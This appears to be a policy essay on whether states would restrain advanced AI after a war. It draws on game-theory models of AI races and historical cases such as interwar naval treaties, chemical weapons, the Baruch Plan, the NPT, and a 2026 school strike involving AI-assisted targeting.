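Repeated play does not always encourage cooperation. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the two end up sabotaging each other. Repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and the prospect of AI-designed "wonder weapons" all make the competition worse in this model. Conditions for nonproliferation may appear only when Root adds dangers that build up over time,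 such as misuse and misalignment. Repeated play has different effects in the two models, but in both of them a large enough shared danger makes cooperation possible.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes the more hopeful argument that the usual assumptions behind racing to superintelligence also give states reasons not to race. Those assumptions are that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. If so, rivals have good reason to attack the leading project, as in MAIM. If the project survives, its owner may lose control of a system strong enough to defeat the world's armies, and the rapid progress needed for a decisive lead would leave little time to make the system safe. Even a system that obeyed its operators would give a few people enough power to overthrow their own government.

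Katzke and Futerman argue that if racing is this dangerous, the game is a stag hunt. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With those numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11% likely to do the same. They conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still be enough, because the two sides need less trust the worse a race would be.

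They also give an example that supports the opposite conclusion. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and estimates a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it estimates a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which could lead to Chinese dominance or to China losing control of its system. A government that cares most about its own survival will build, even though doing so risks everyone's survival. Governments might well reason this way after a war.

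The argument depends on assumptions that it borrows from advocates of racing and that Katzke and Futerman do not themselves defend. It also applies less strongly to some governments. A dictator might worry about a coup by the people who ran the system, but would be unlikely to care about the loss of democratic checks.

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon doubts the assumption of a decisive advantage. He argues that AGI would give no state a reliable way to destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces or a perfect defence against them. If that is right, losing the race would matter less. In the worked example, halving what the winner gains and the loser loses also halves the trust needed, from 50% to 25% when the danger is 20%. But another contributor, Karl Mueller, points out that governments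 act on what they believe. Leaders who wrongly think a rival is about to neutralise their missiles may still attack.

### Why inspection can fail

States sign few arms control treaties, which is puzzling if a treaty would save both sides the cost of an arms race and inspectors could catch cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspections that reveal enough to verify compliance may also expose a state to attack. In their model, one state can arm, and the other can monitor it or respond by going to war or building more arms of its own. A deal must give the monitoring state a high enough chance of catching cheating to deter it, but not so much information that the monitoring state would rather attack using that information than keep the deal. For example, no deal is possible if deterring cheating takes a 70% chance of detection but any access that gives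 more than a 50% chance would make an attack too tempting.

Surprisingly, the temptation to cheat is not enough to prevent a deal in this model. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, it could allow full inspections at no risk, and the two sides could always reach agreement. Deals can fail because inspections also reveal other information, which the inspecting state cannot commit to ignoring.

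Two of their three sets of cases follow a major war. Iraq had suspended its programmes to build weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it obstructed inspectors until the American invasion of 2003. The United States was trying to have Saddam Hussein overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam, so inspectors could not examine the programmes without learning about his security. American officials mostly took the obstruction as proof that Iraq had weapons to hide.

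Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build in plain sight, so countries could check compliance through spies and newspapers. Limits on aircraft would have required inspectors, because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Britain refused inspection partly because it would reveal the "bareness of the cupboard", as the First Lord of the Admiralty called its forces' shortage of supplies.

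The superpowers later worked around the problem for one class of nuclear missiles. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then decided it could not accept them itself. The 1987 treaty succeeded after negotiators devised narrower inspections, including a sensor at a single factory that could detect a banned missile without revealing details of other missiles. The arms races that Coe and Vaynman study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries.

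Katzke and Futerman concede that general controls on AI would probably fail, because armies and businesses use the same systems. They think a superintelligence project would be easier to control, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can already see and that a state could keep separate from its military computers. They accept that control would become harder if developers could train such a system across many small sites or with far less computing power.

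Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are less hopeful in their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where civilian and military uses look alike and inspectors could not check one without exposing the other. Inspectors who examine a leading AI model might learn a lot about a country's armed forces and companies, whereas nuclear inspectors who visit a power station learn little about its tanks and aircraft.

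Vaynman and Volpe write about peacetime. A war would make monitoring easier in one way, because there would be fewer data centres to watch, but it could also make it harder. A country with only a few data centres left might have to run its army and its research on the same machines, and a list of the surviving sites would give targets to an enemy that had recently bombed others. A complete ban would require especially close monitoring. Coe and Vaynman note that holding a state to a hundred nuclear weapons takes less monitoring than holding it to none, because a few hidden weapons matter more when nobody else has any. A hidden superintelligence would likewise matter more if no other country had one.

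However, their model leaves out one reason for hope. It includes the expense of arms but not the danger they can pose to the country that owns them. If survivors believed that AI could destroy the country that built it, they would have more to gain from a deal and could accept weaker inspections.

### Promises that may not last

A frightened country that came out of the war far ahead could safely refrain from building advanced AI for as long as its enemy was unable to build it. In ten or fifteen years the enemy might have chip plants again. It could promise now never to use them for advanced AI, but the commitment problem would return as the two sides recovered at different speeds. The leading country might build advanced AI while it was still ahead, or bomb the new plants. The enemy would have just as little reason to trust a leading country that built superintelligence and promised to leave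 the enemy alone.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might make a promise like the leader's believable. The paper uses "restraint" to mean that a state with powerful AI does not use it to threaten its rivals' survival, rather than that a state declines to build it. But a believable promise would also give states less reason to build, because coming second would be less frightening. In the worked example, if the promise cut both the winner's gain and the loser's loss from 10 to 2, the trust needed at a danger of 20% would fall from 50% to 10%.

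In this model, one state is about to gain a decisive advantage, and its rival cannot tell whether that state is aggressive. The rival can start a preventive war or wait. Gestures of goodwill made in advance do not help, even if they require a large sacrifice, because an aggressive state has even more to gain from being left in peace and will make the same sacrifice. A penalty that falls only on a state that breaks its promise can work, but it must be larger than everything that state could gain by exploiting its advantage. A bad reputation is unlikely to be a large enough penalty for a country that no longer needs anyone's goodwill.

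Patell and Guest therefore consider more drastic measures. A state could keep many of its AI chips in another country, which would seize or destroy them if the state broke its word. It could also build weapons that fire only in response to an attack. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to agree to such measures today. They see less need for these measures if rivals doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, since a little reassurance might then be enough to prevent an attack.

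Even a rival that trusts the present government must allow for a more aggressive one later. In the model, the rival will keep the peace only if the chance of such a change is no greater than its loss from war divided by its loss from subjugation. If it would lose 30 from war and 100 from subjugation, it can tolerate a 30% chance. A recent war could move this limit either way. An exhausted country might dread another war and accept more risk, while one whose cities were already in ruins might feel that it had little left to lose and accept less. Mueller warns that a reputation changes slowly and that foreign audiences can nearly always find something that fits their suspicions.

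But in her book on arms control, Vaynman argues that uncertainty after a change of leaders or social unrest can also make agreement between enemies possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026). States have managed arms control in tense periods as well as calmer ones, according to an analysis in War on the Rocks. If the war brought down one of the governments that fought it, the enemy might listen to the new leaders even if it would not have listened to the old ones.

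## What states did after earlier wars and disasters

The years after the First World War are the closest historical parallel to the aftermath of a war blamed on AI, because many people believed that an arms race had caused the 1914 war. Governments responded by promising general disarmament, limiting their battleships and banning the use of poison gas, but twenty years later they were fighting a worse war.

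### Blaming the arms race for 1914

Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, warned early in 1914 that excessive spending on arms "must lead to a catastrophe". According to History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?*, the peacemakers of 1919 agreed with him, so they made disarmament one of the aims of the League of Nations, which they founded to prevent another war. Historians now think the arms race played a smaller part in causing the war. The encyclopedia entry *Arms race prior to 1914, armament policy*, from 1914-1918-online, lists other causes such as ethnic rivalry, militaristic culture and domestic unrest, but still holds that the naval race between Britain and Germany helped to turn a European war into a world war. Survivors can evidently blame a technology for a war even when the causes are mixed, which supports one part of the hopeful view that nations would refrain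 from rebuilding advanced AI.

After the First World War, the Covenant of the League of Nations committed its members only weakly to disarmament. In Article 8, they recognised that peace required them to reduce armaments "to the lowest point consistent with national safety", but the article set no numerical limits and no deadline. The League's Council would draw up plans for reductions, which each government could adopt or ignore. Members also promised to exchange "full and frank information" about their forces and about industries that they could convert to war production.

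The Allies set numerical limits on Germany's forces. In June 1919 they told the German delegates that German disarmament would hasten a general reduction, according to the notes to the U.S. State Department's *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*. The general reduction hardly happened. David Lloyd George, Britain's prime minister at the peace conference, later complained in *Europe Still Arming* that Europe had more men under arms than in 1913–14. The American lawyer David Hunter Miller, in *The Geneva Protocol*, found almost no reduction or limitation of arms except at sea. Some countries cut their forces without a treaty. The United States reduced its army from about 4 million men to 118,000, though American diplomats admitted this was easier for a country with oceans on both sides.

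The League of Nations opened a World Disarmament Conference in Geneva in February 1932. President Hoover proposed cutting all armies and battle fleets by a third and abolishing tanks and chemical weapons. France wanted a way to verify the cuts. American governments had for years refused to let foreigners inspect their forces and insisted that arms limits rest on good faith. Washington agreed to inspection in June 1932, but by then the French also wanted a guarantee of military help if someone attacked them, according to American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament Between the world wars 1919 1939*.

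Germany wanted equal treatment, and in December 1932 Britain, France and Italy promised it "equality of rights in a system which would provide security for all nations". Hitler took power less than two months later. Germany left the disarmament conference in October 1933, blaming the heavily armed states for failing to disarm, and the conference gradually broke up without an agreement.

The 1930s changed the lesson people drew from the First World War. The belief that armaments had caused the war guided policy for less than 20 years. It lost its force when a hostile government started to rearm, without anyone having disproved it. According to History News Network, the new conventional wisdom was that Britain, France and the United States had armed too little, and Cold War hawks were still using that argument decades later. The article calls this lesson crude. A belief that AI had caused a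 war could likewise weaken as soon as one side appeared to be rebuilding.

### Why the battleship limits worked for a while

Governments had more success limiting their navies. The United States and Japan kept up large naval programmes after the war, and Britain had to try to match them. Before the end of 1921, shipyards were building more than 200 warships. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, invited the other naval powers to Washington and surprised them with a detailed plan in his opening speech. The countries would stop building capital ships (battleships and other large warships) for ten years, scrap those under construction, and fix the total tonnage of the American, British and Japanese fleets in the ratio 10:10:6. The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 followed this plan closely, with smaller shares for France and Italy.

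Japan accepted the worst terms. Its navy calculated that it needed 70% of its opponent's strength to win a war in the western Pacific, and Hughes offered 60% because American admirals had made much the same calculation. In 1914-1918-online, the historian Tadashi Nakatani credits Japan's chief delegate, Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, with overruling furious officers to protect the budget and relations with the United States. In return, Japan won a ban on new fortifications on many Pacific islands, which made an American attack harder.

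The limits lasted until 31 December 1936, nearly 15 years after the powers signed them. They held partly because, as Coe and Vaynman point out, nobody could build a battleship in secret. All three main parties also wanted to save money, and they had temporarily settled their quarrels over China. In the 1930s Japan's leaders decided to dominate China and Southeast Asia. They demanded a fleet as large as the American and British ones and left the treaty system when the others refused.

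In *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (2022), Matthew Costlow, a former Pentagon official, doubts that the Washington Naval Treaty did much even while it lasted. He argues that it confirmed cuts governments had already decided on. Since 1919 Britain had based its military budgets on the assumption that it would fight no great war for ten years. Katō said privately that Japan had no chance of building the fleet it had planned. The competition also moved to cruisers, which the treaty left unlimited in number, and Japan soon led the world in designing heavy cruisers.

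Costlow also blames the treaty for the slow American and British rearmament of the 1930s, which gave Japan a reason to attack before they caught up. That charge is less convincing, because Costlow also says that the United States sometimes built fewer ships than the treaty allowed. And a treaty that only confirms existing intentions can still be useful, because each government might have abandoned its cuts if it had not known that the others were cutting too.

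The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 suggests that exhausted countries can stop an expensive race, and frontier AI is very expensive. After a war, finance ministers might be the strongest advocates of restraint. A limit on the largest data centres might push the competition into smaller ones or into more efficient methods, much as the treaty's limit on battleships pushed it into cruisers. But the countries that negotiated in Washington had not just fought each other. Eight of the nine had been on the winning side of the First World War, the Netherlands had been neutral, and Germany was absent. The treaty is therefore poor evidence about whether recent enemies would agree to limits, though it is good evidence about exhausted allies.

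### Why armies held back gas but used bombers

European governments banned gas-filled projectiles in 1899, but this did little to protect soldiers in the First World War. On 22 April 1915, at Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened 5,730 canisters by hand and let 170 tons of chlorine drift towards the Allied trenches. When Britain and France protested, Germany replied that the ban covered only projectiles. The British used chlorine a few months later, and soon both sides were firing gas shells. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) estimate that gas killed 90,000 people, less than 1% of the war's dead.

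The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. It did not stop anyone from making or storing them, and many governments declared that they would no longer be bound if an enemy used gas, so in practice it was a promise not to use gas first. When the Second World War began, all the major powers had chemical weapons, and Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each held tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas. Yet apart from a few incidents in Poland, European armies did not use gas against each other in battle, though Germany did use it to murder prisoners in the Holocaust.

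Fear of retaliation explains much of this restraint. In 1942 Churchill threatened to gas German cities if Germany used gas against the Soviet Union, according to The National Interest's *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War (That Never Happened)*. He later called it absurd to bring morality into the matter. Governments were more willing to use gas when the enemy could not respond in kind. Italy used it in Ethiopia in 1936 and Japan used it in China, according to EuropeNow's *Holding Their Breath*, a review of Marion Girard Dorsey's history of the subject.

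Scharre and Lamberth put more weight on what armies had learned about gas by 1939, which was that it would make the fighting more horrible without winning the war. Armies had not known this in 1915, when both sides were desperate to break the stalemate in the trenches. Germany also feared that France would use gas first, and false reports in American newspapers about a French gas shell may have added to that fear.

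Germany was also short of raw materials and was winning its early campaigns without gas, as Legro (2000) points out in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*. But neither these reasons nor fear of retaliation can be the whole explanation, because in scores of wars, states with chemical weapons did not use them even though their opponents had none (American Legion, 2013). The stigma gas acquired in the trenches probably also made some difference.

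Gas is the most encouraging example for anyone who hopes that survivors would renounce AI, since people mostly stopped using it after experiencing its horrors. But they had also found that it was not very useful, whereas survivors of a war fought with AI would probably have seen it find targets and guide missiles effectively. If nobody had yet built superintelligence, it would be in the same position as gas in 1914, when nobody knew what gas could do and each side feared that the other would find out first.

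The gas ban also depended on the difference between owning a weapon and using it. A government could keep mustard gas in a warehouse as insurance and still obey the Protocol. That kind of compromise would be harder with advanced AI, because a misaligned superintelligence could be dangerous as soon as it existed. Scharre and Lamberth add that a ban on AI would be much less clear than a ban on gas, and compare it to nineteenth-century states promising not to use industrial technology in war.

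States did not sign a ban on possessing chemical weapons until 1993, 68 years after the Geneva Protocol. By 2022 they had destroyed 99% of the stocks they had declared. The matching ban on biological weapons dates from 1972. The Soviet Union signed it while secretly building a large new biological weapons programme, which it kept going into the 1990s.

By contrast, governments did not restrict bombing from the air after the same war. German raids killed about 1,400 people in Britain, far fewer than the 700,000 soldiers from the British Isles who died, but the raids terrified Londoners. In 1923 lawyers and diplomats drafted rules to protect civilians from bombing. The rules were complicated, partly because ports and factories are usually in cities, and governments never adopted them. Meanwhile the Royal Air Force built long-range bombers. Its leaders had seen how badly the raids frightened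 their own people, and concluded that heavier raids would break an enemy's morale. In the next war, air forces destroyed whole cities and killed hundreds of thousands of civilians.

The histories of gas and bombers therefore support opposite conclusions about how survivors of a war behave. The British feared bombing and responded by preparing to do more of it. Scharre and Lamberth conclude from dozens of such cases that a weapon's military value matters most in whether states will give it up. By that measure, AI looks more like the bomber than gas.

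### The plan to put atomic energy under international control

After the Second World War, the United States proposed a far more ambitious scheme than any of the interwar treaties. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, published a report written mainly by a group of advisers. David Lilienthal, who ran a public electricity company, chaired the group, which included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The advisers thought inspection alone would fail, because the same uranium and many of the same plants could be used for either power stations or bombs.

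The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed that an international authority control uranium and do all the dangerous work itself. Countries could still do safe kinds of nuclear research. Any national uranium plant would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to judge its purpose. If a government seized the authority's plants on its territory, other governments would see this at once and have time to respond before it could make many bombs.

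In June 1946, Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a modified version of the Acheson-Lilienthal plan for international control of atomic energy. He added punishments for violators and insisted that no great power could veto them. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs before they discussed controls. When the UN's atomic energy commission voted in December, the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan had no real chance of being adopted after that. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

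*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of what researchers have learned from nuclear history, cites a study that concluded the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. This suspicion was reasonable, because the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its own programme while the controls were being set up and the United States still had bombs. The Soviet proposal moved the risk to the Americans. Neither side found a sequence that the other would accept, which is another example of the commitment problem.

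Even so, the Baruch Plan got further than a cynic might have expected. A study of it by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, excerpted in BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, concludes that radical schemes for international control can win wide support, even from sceptics. That support may be "tenuous and fleeting", and secrecy, muddled policymaking and worries about security can all undermine it. If the same happened after a war over AI, governments might seriously consider international control for a year or two. They would need a workable plan ready, because the opportunity might be gone by the time they had written one.

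In some ways the prospects for agreement were better in 1946 than they would be after a war over AI. The United States and the Soviet Union had been allies until the previous year, and neither had attacked the other. They still failed to agree, and they signed no treaty limiting nuclear tests until 1963, the year after the Cuban Missile Crisis. In another way the prospects were worse, because the United States had a nuclear monopoly that it did not want to give up early, and the Soviet Union was determined to end it. A war that destroyed both sides' data centres might leave no such monopoly to argue about, although each side would still wonder what weights and chips the other had hidden.

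People also had less reason to reject the atomic bomb than survivors might have to reject AI, because Americans mostly credited the bomb with ending the war and did not blame it for starting one.

### Imposed restraint on Germany and Japan

Victors have also imposed restraint on the countries they defeated. In 1919 the Allies limited Germany's army to 100,000 men and banned the country from having tanks, submarines, military aircraft and poison gas. German officers evaded the limits almost from the start, and in the 1920s they secretly trained pilots and tank crews at bases in the Soviet Union. Allied inspectors left in 1927. In 1935 Hitler openly rejected the restrictions, and the Allies did not enforce them.

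Permanent inspection might have made evasion harder, but President Woodrow Wilson had opposed it at the peace conference because he feared a precedent that would let foreigners inspect the United States. Broken promises of wider disarmament gave Germans a grievance that even moderate politicians could use. The Allies had left Germany's industry, officer corps and most of its territory intact, so it could rearm quickly once it had a government willing to take the risk.

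In 1945 the Allies went much further. They occupied all of Germany and Japan, disbanded both countries' armed forces and put many of their leaders on trial. In Japan, American troops destroyed the country's cyclotrons, machines that physicists used for research, and American scientists protested. Japan's 1947 constitution renounced war. The occupiers relaxed the restrictions as they began to want allies in the Cold War. Japan established its Self-Defense Forces in 1954, and in 1955 West Germany joined NATO and began to build a new army. West Germany promised not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory.

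Germany and Japan have had the money and skill to build nuclear weapons for decades, but neither has done so. The bans that the victors imposed gradually became something close to voluntary restraint. Public revulsion at the war helped, especially in Japan after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. But both countries also grew rich under American protection, so they had less need for nuclear weapons than a country facing its enemies alone. Germany in the 1920s had no such protector and had many reasons to want the postwar settlement overturned.

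A victor that wanted to ban AI in a defeated country might therefore need to occupy it for years and then defend it for decades. It could hardly do this to a great power that still had nuclear weapons. A limited war over AI would be more likely to end as the First World War did, with a resentful state that kept its engineers and factories. After that war, Germany had to hide tanks and aircraft in another country. A copy of a model's weights would be much easier to hide, although the data centre needed to train a stronger model would not be.

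The Allies kept the weapons they denied to Germany and Japan, and the United States built thousands more atomic bombs while both countries had none. Even if the victor of an AI war stopped the losers from rebuilding advanced AI, it might remain free to build its own.

### When disasters have led to treaties

Peacetime disasters offer more examples than great-power wars do. A comparative study of warning shots and international agreements covers the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the thinning of the ozone layer, and Covid-19. The author chose them because they are well documented, have clear boundaries, often come up in discussions of AI governance, and led to different amounts of cooperation.

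The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 released little radiation and caused no immediate deaths, but around 140,000 people left the area. The United States reformed its nuclear regulator, and the industry set up its own body to inspect plants. Other countries sent observers and revised their emergency plans. No treaty followed because the damage had stayed inside the United States, whose government could fix the faults itself.

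The Chernobyl accident spread radioactive material over much of Europe in 1986. The Soviet government said nothing until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. Within five months, states had agreed on two binding conventions, one on warning each other about nuclear accidents and one on helping each other respond. They could move so quickly because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already existed, had experts whom both Cold War blocs trusted, and included the Soviet Union as a member.

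Scientists first warned in 1974 that common industrial chemicals could destroy the ozone layer, and manufacturers resisted regulation for ten years. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica, which made the danger vivid. By then the chemical company DuPont had profitable substitutes, so it began to support regulation, and the Reagan administration supported a strong treaty. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has cut the world's use of these chemicals by 98% from its 1990 level.

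Covid-19 did far more damage than any of these and led to a weaker agreement. Countries took more than three years to negotiate the pandemic treaty that the World Health Organization adopted in 2025. The treaty has no direct means of enforcement, and the United States has not joined. The dispute over the virus's origin made cooperation harder.

From these cases, the study draws five conditions that make a treaty more likely: a competent institution already exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, the main governments' interests align, and someone has a solution ready to use. Four main cases are too few to show which conditions matter most, and the study presents the list as a rough guide. Meeting some of the conditions doesn't guarantee a treaty. The 2011 Fukushima accident received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, the IAEA already existed, and the cause was clear,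 but states agreed only on a non-binding action plan.

The score for a war blamed on AI depends on what people thought AI had done. The table compares a war that states fought over who would lead in AI with one that an AI started by acting on its own. The scores are rough judgements.

| Condition | War over leadership in AI | War started by an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Competent institution | Weak, since AI has no equivalent of the IAEA | Weak, for the same reason |
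| Clear cause | Weak, because each side would blame the other | Strong if records survive and both sides believe them |
| Harm across borders | Strong | Strong |
| Shared interests | Weak, because each side fears the other's AI | Fairly strong, because any country's AI might do it again |
| Ready solution | Partial, since treaty drafts exist but remain untested | Partial, for the same reason |

A war over leadership would clearly meet only one of the conditions, and even that similarity to Chernobyl is misleading. Chernobyl's fallout crossed borders by accident, while governments at war would have done most of the harm to each other on purpose, which is a poor basis for solidarity. A war started by an AI would meet the conditions much better, perhaps about as well as Chernobyl did, except that the institution would be missing.

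Even a good score might not lead states to give up AI. After Chernobyl, states promised to warn and help each other, but they kept their reactors. Among these cases, only the ozone treaty made countries abandon a technology, and manufacturers had a replacement they wanted to sell. Advanced AI has no obvious replacement, especially for a government that values it as a weapon. If a war over AI led to the kind of treaty that Chernobyl did, governments might agree to report dangerous AI incidents and set up a hotline while they continued to build advanced AI.

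### The strike on the school in Minab

The American strike on an Iranian school in 2026, a much smaller event, gives some idea of how hard it can be to establish what AI did. On 28 February, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Reports of the American inquiry put the toll at 123 children, while a UN mission counted 157 deaths in all. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, but a wall had separated the two for about ten years and the school had its own website, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026).

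American forces were using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combined satellite images with other intelligence and suggested targets. The system, which included Anthropic's model Claude, helped them hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The analyst's note, which others had missed, recorded changes at the site in 2019, but it was in a system with no link to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026).

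The Pentagon has investigated but had not published its findings by late November, according to Newsweek. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Officials who knew about the inquiry told Bloomberg that some military staff had relied too heavily on Maven and had expected it to flag outdated intelligence. They also blamed the rush to prepare targets and cuts to the teams that protect civilians, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

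Others say AI was not at fault. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software failed, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. Former military officials told the news site Semafor that people were to blame because they had given Maven old information. The retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in June that a human always makes the final decision, but he did not know whether Claude had played any part in this strike, The Next Web reported.

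These accounts are compatible, since people can make a decision themselves while trusting a machine too much. But everyone involved can use them to blame someone else. The strike happened on a known date and involved one military's software, and the records and most of the witnesses on the American side survived. If people still dispute its cause nine months later, two enemies are unlikely to agree quickly about what AI did in a war that destroyed many of the records.

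In March, more than 120 Democrats in the House and 46 in the Senate wrote to the Pentagon to demand answers. The House members asked whether AI had identified the school as a target. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, but the US government denied committing one. Palantir built new tools to re-examine the intelligence behind each target and catch errors that human reviewers had missed.

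It is not clear that any government limited its military AI because of the strike. The US Treasury secretary said American and Chinese leaders agreed in November that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but none of the written statements released after their talks mentioned this agreement. Such a rule might not have saved the school if Petraeus is right that a human made the final decision.

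## How nonproliferation has fared between hostile states

American and Soviet diplomats drafted most of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in the 1960s, when each country had nuclear missiles aimed at the other and Soviet-made missiles were shooting down American pilots over Vietnam. This history weakens the argument that a great-power war would make a treaty on advanced AI impossible, because that argument assumes that nonproliferation needs trust between the leading powers.

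### What the treaty asks of its members

The NPT came into force in 1970 and divides its members into two classes. The United States, Russia (as heir to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China count as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a bomb before 1967. Article I, in the IAEA's *Text of the NPT* (1985), forbids these five to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone. The other members promise never to make or acquire them. In exchange, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament. The treaty now has 191 members, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

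Inspectors from the IAEA check that the members without nuclear weapons keep their promise. Each country declares its nuclear material and plants. The inspectors compare the records with what they find, seal containers and install cameras. With these checks, which the agency calls safeguards, they try to find out if a bomb's worth of material goes missing, and to do so early enough for other governments to respond.

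The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) does not require the five nuclear powers to accept safeguards. Other members have complained about this exemption since the 1960s, but it helps to explain how enemies could sign the same treaty. In Coe and Vaynman's model, arms control fails when inspections would reveal too much to a rival. Neither superpower had to show the other anything under the NPT, because the inspectors went to countries like Sweden and Japan.

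A member can also leave the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country" (Bunn and Timerbaev 2005). It has to give its reasons to the other members and the UN Security Council, but nobody has to agree with them. A country could therefore build up a nuclear industry while complying with the treaty and then leave to make weapons.

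### Why Cold War enemies wanted it

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and for almost two weeks the superpowers were closer to nuclear war than they had ever been. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then withdrew the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey.

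During the Cuban missile crisis, the American and Soviet governments learned about their allies as well as each other. At the height of the crisis, Fidel Castro urged Khrushchev to launch a nuclear strike if the Americans invaded Cuba. The Soviet Union had also sent nearly a hundred smaller nuclear warheads to the island and had considered leaving them with the Cuban army. Within weeks, Soviet officials decided against it and took the warheads home.

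In March 1963 Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. China, which the Soviet Union had helped until 1959 but now regarded as a rival, tested a bomb in October 1964. Each new nuclear state could draw the superpowers into a war they didn't intend, and would reduce their advantage over other countries. The preamble in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* mentions only the reason that was easier to defend publicly, that proliferation would make nuclear war more likely.

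The UN General Assembly backed an Irish proposal for a nonproliferation treaty in 1961, the year before the Cuban missile crisis made the danger vivid. The superpowers needed almost six years after the crisis to finish the treaty. West Germany was the main obstacle. The United States wanted a NATO fleet with nuclear missiles and crews from several countries, and the Soviet Union would not sign anything that might give German sailors a role in firing nuclear weapons. Washington gave up the plan for the fleet in the mid-1960s. In turn, Moscow tolerated American nuclear bombs in West Germany as long as Americans kept control of them.

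The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on 1 July 1968. Seven weeks later, Soviet tanks entered Prague. The US Senate postponed its vote but approved the treaty the following March.

Enemies can agree to keep a weapon from others even when relations are tense, but survivors of a great-power war might not be able to do the same. The Cuban crisis stopped short of war and killed very few people, and afterward both governments still had their cities, their embassies and a habit of talking to each other. In 1963 they set up a hotline and signed a ban on most nuclear tests. Leaders whose capitals had been destroyed would probably negotiate less pragmatically.

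### What protection is worth

Many countries could join the NPT because an ally's nuclear weapons protected them. West Germany, Japan and South Korea all relied on American protection, though South Korea came closest of the three to building its own weapons. It began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, when the United States was withdrawing troops from Asia. American officials threatened to end the alliance, and South Korea gave up its plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium and ratified the NPT in 1975.

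Countries without such an ally got a much weaker assurance. In 1968 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union promised to seek immediate help from the Security Council, where each had a veto, for any member of the Nonproliferation Treaty that was attacked or threatened with nuclear weapons. India, which had fought a war with China in 1962, thought the promise worthless and never signed the treaty.

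In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory and join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Ukraine never had full control of the warheads, so it might not have been able to use them as a deterrent. Even so, any government deciding whether to trade a weapon for a written assurance will consider what happened to Ukraine.

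A war over AI would directly test the security guarantees that protectors give their allies. Allies whose protector kept them safe might be content to leave advanced AI to it, but an ally that lost cities while its protector hesitated would want advanced AI of its own.

### How states have escaped the rules

Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, since most countries never tried very hard to build or acquire the weapons. The cases where nonproliferation failed are more instructive, because they have different causes and hostility between the great powers explains only some of them.

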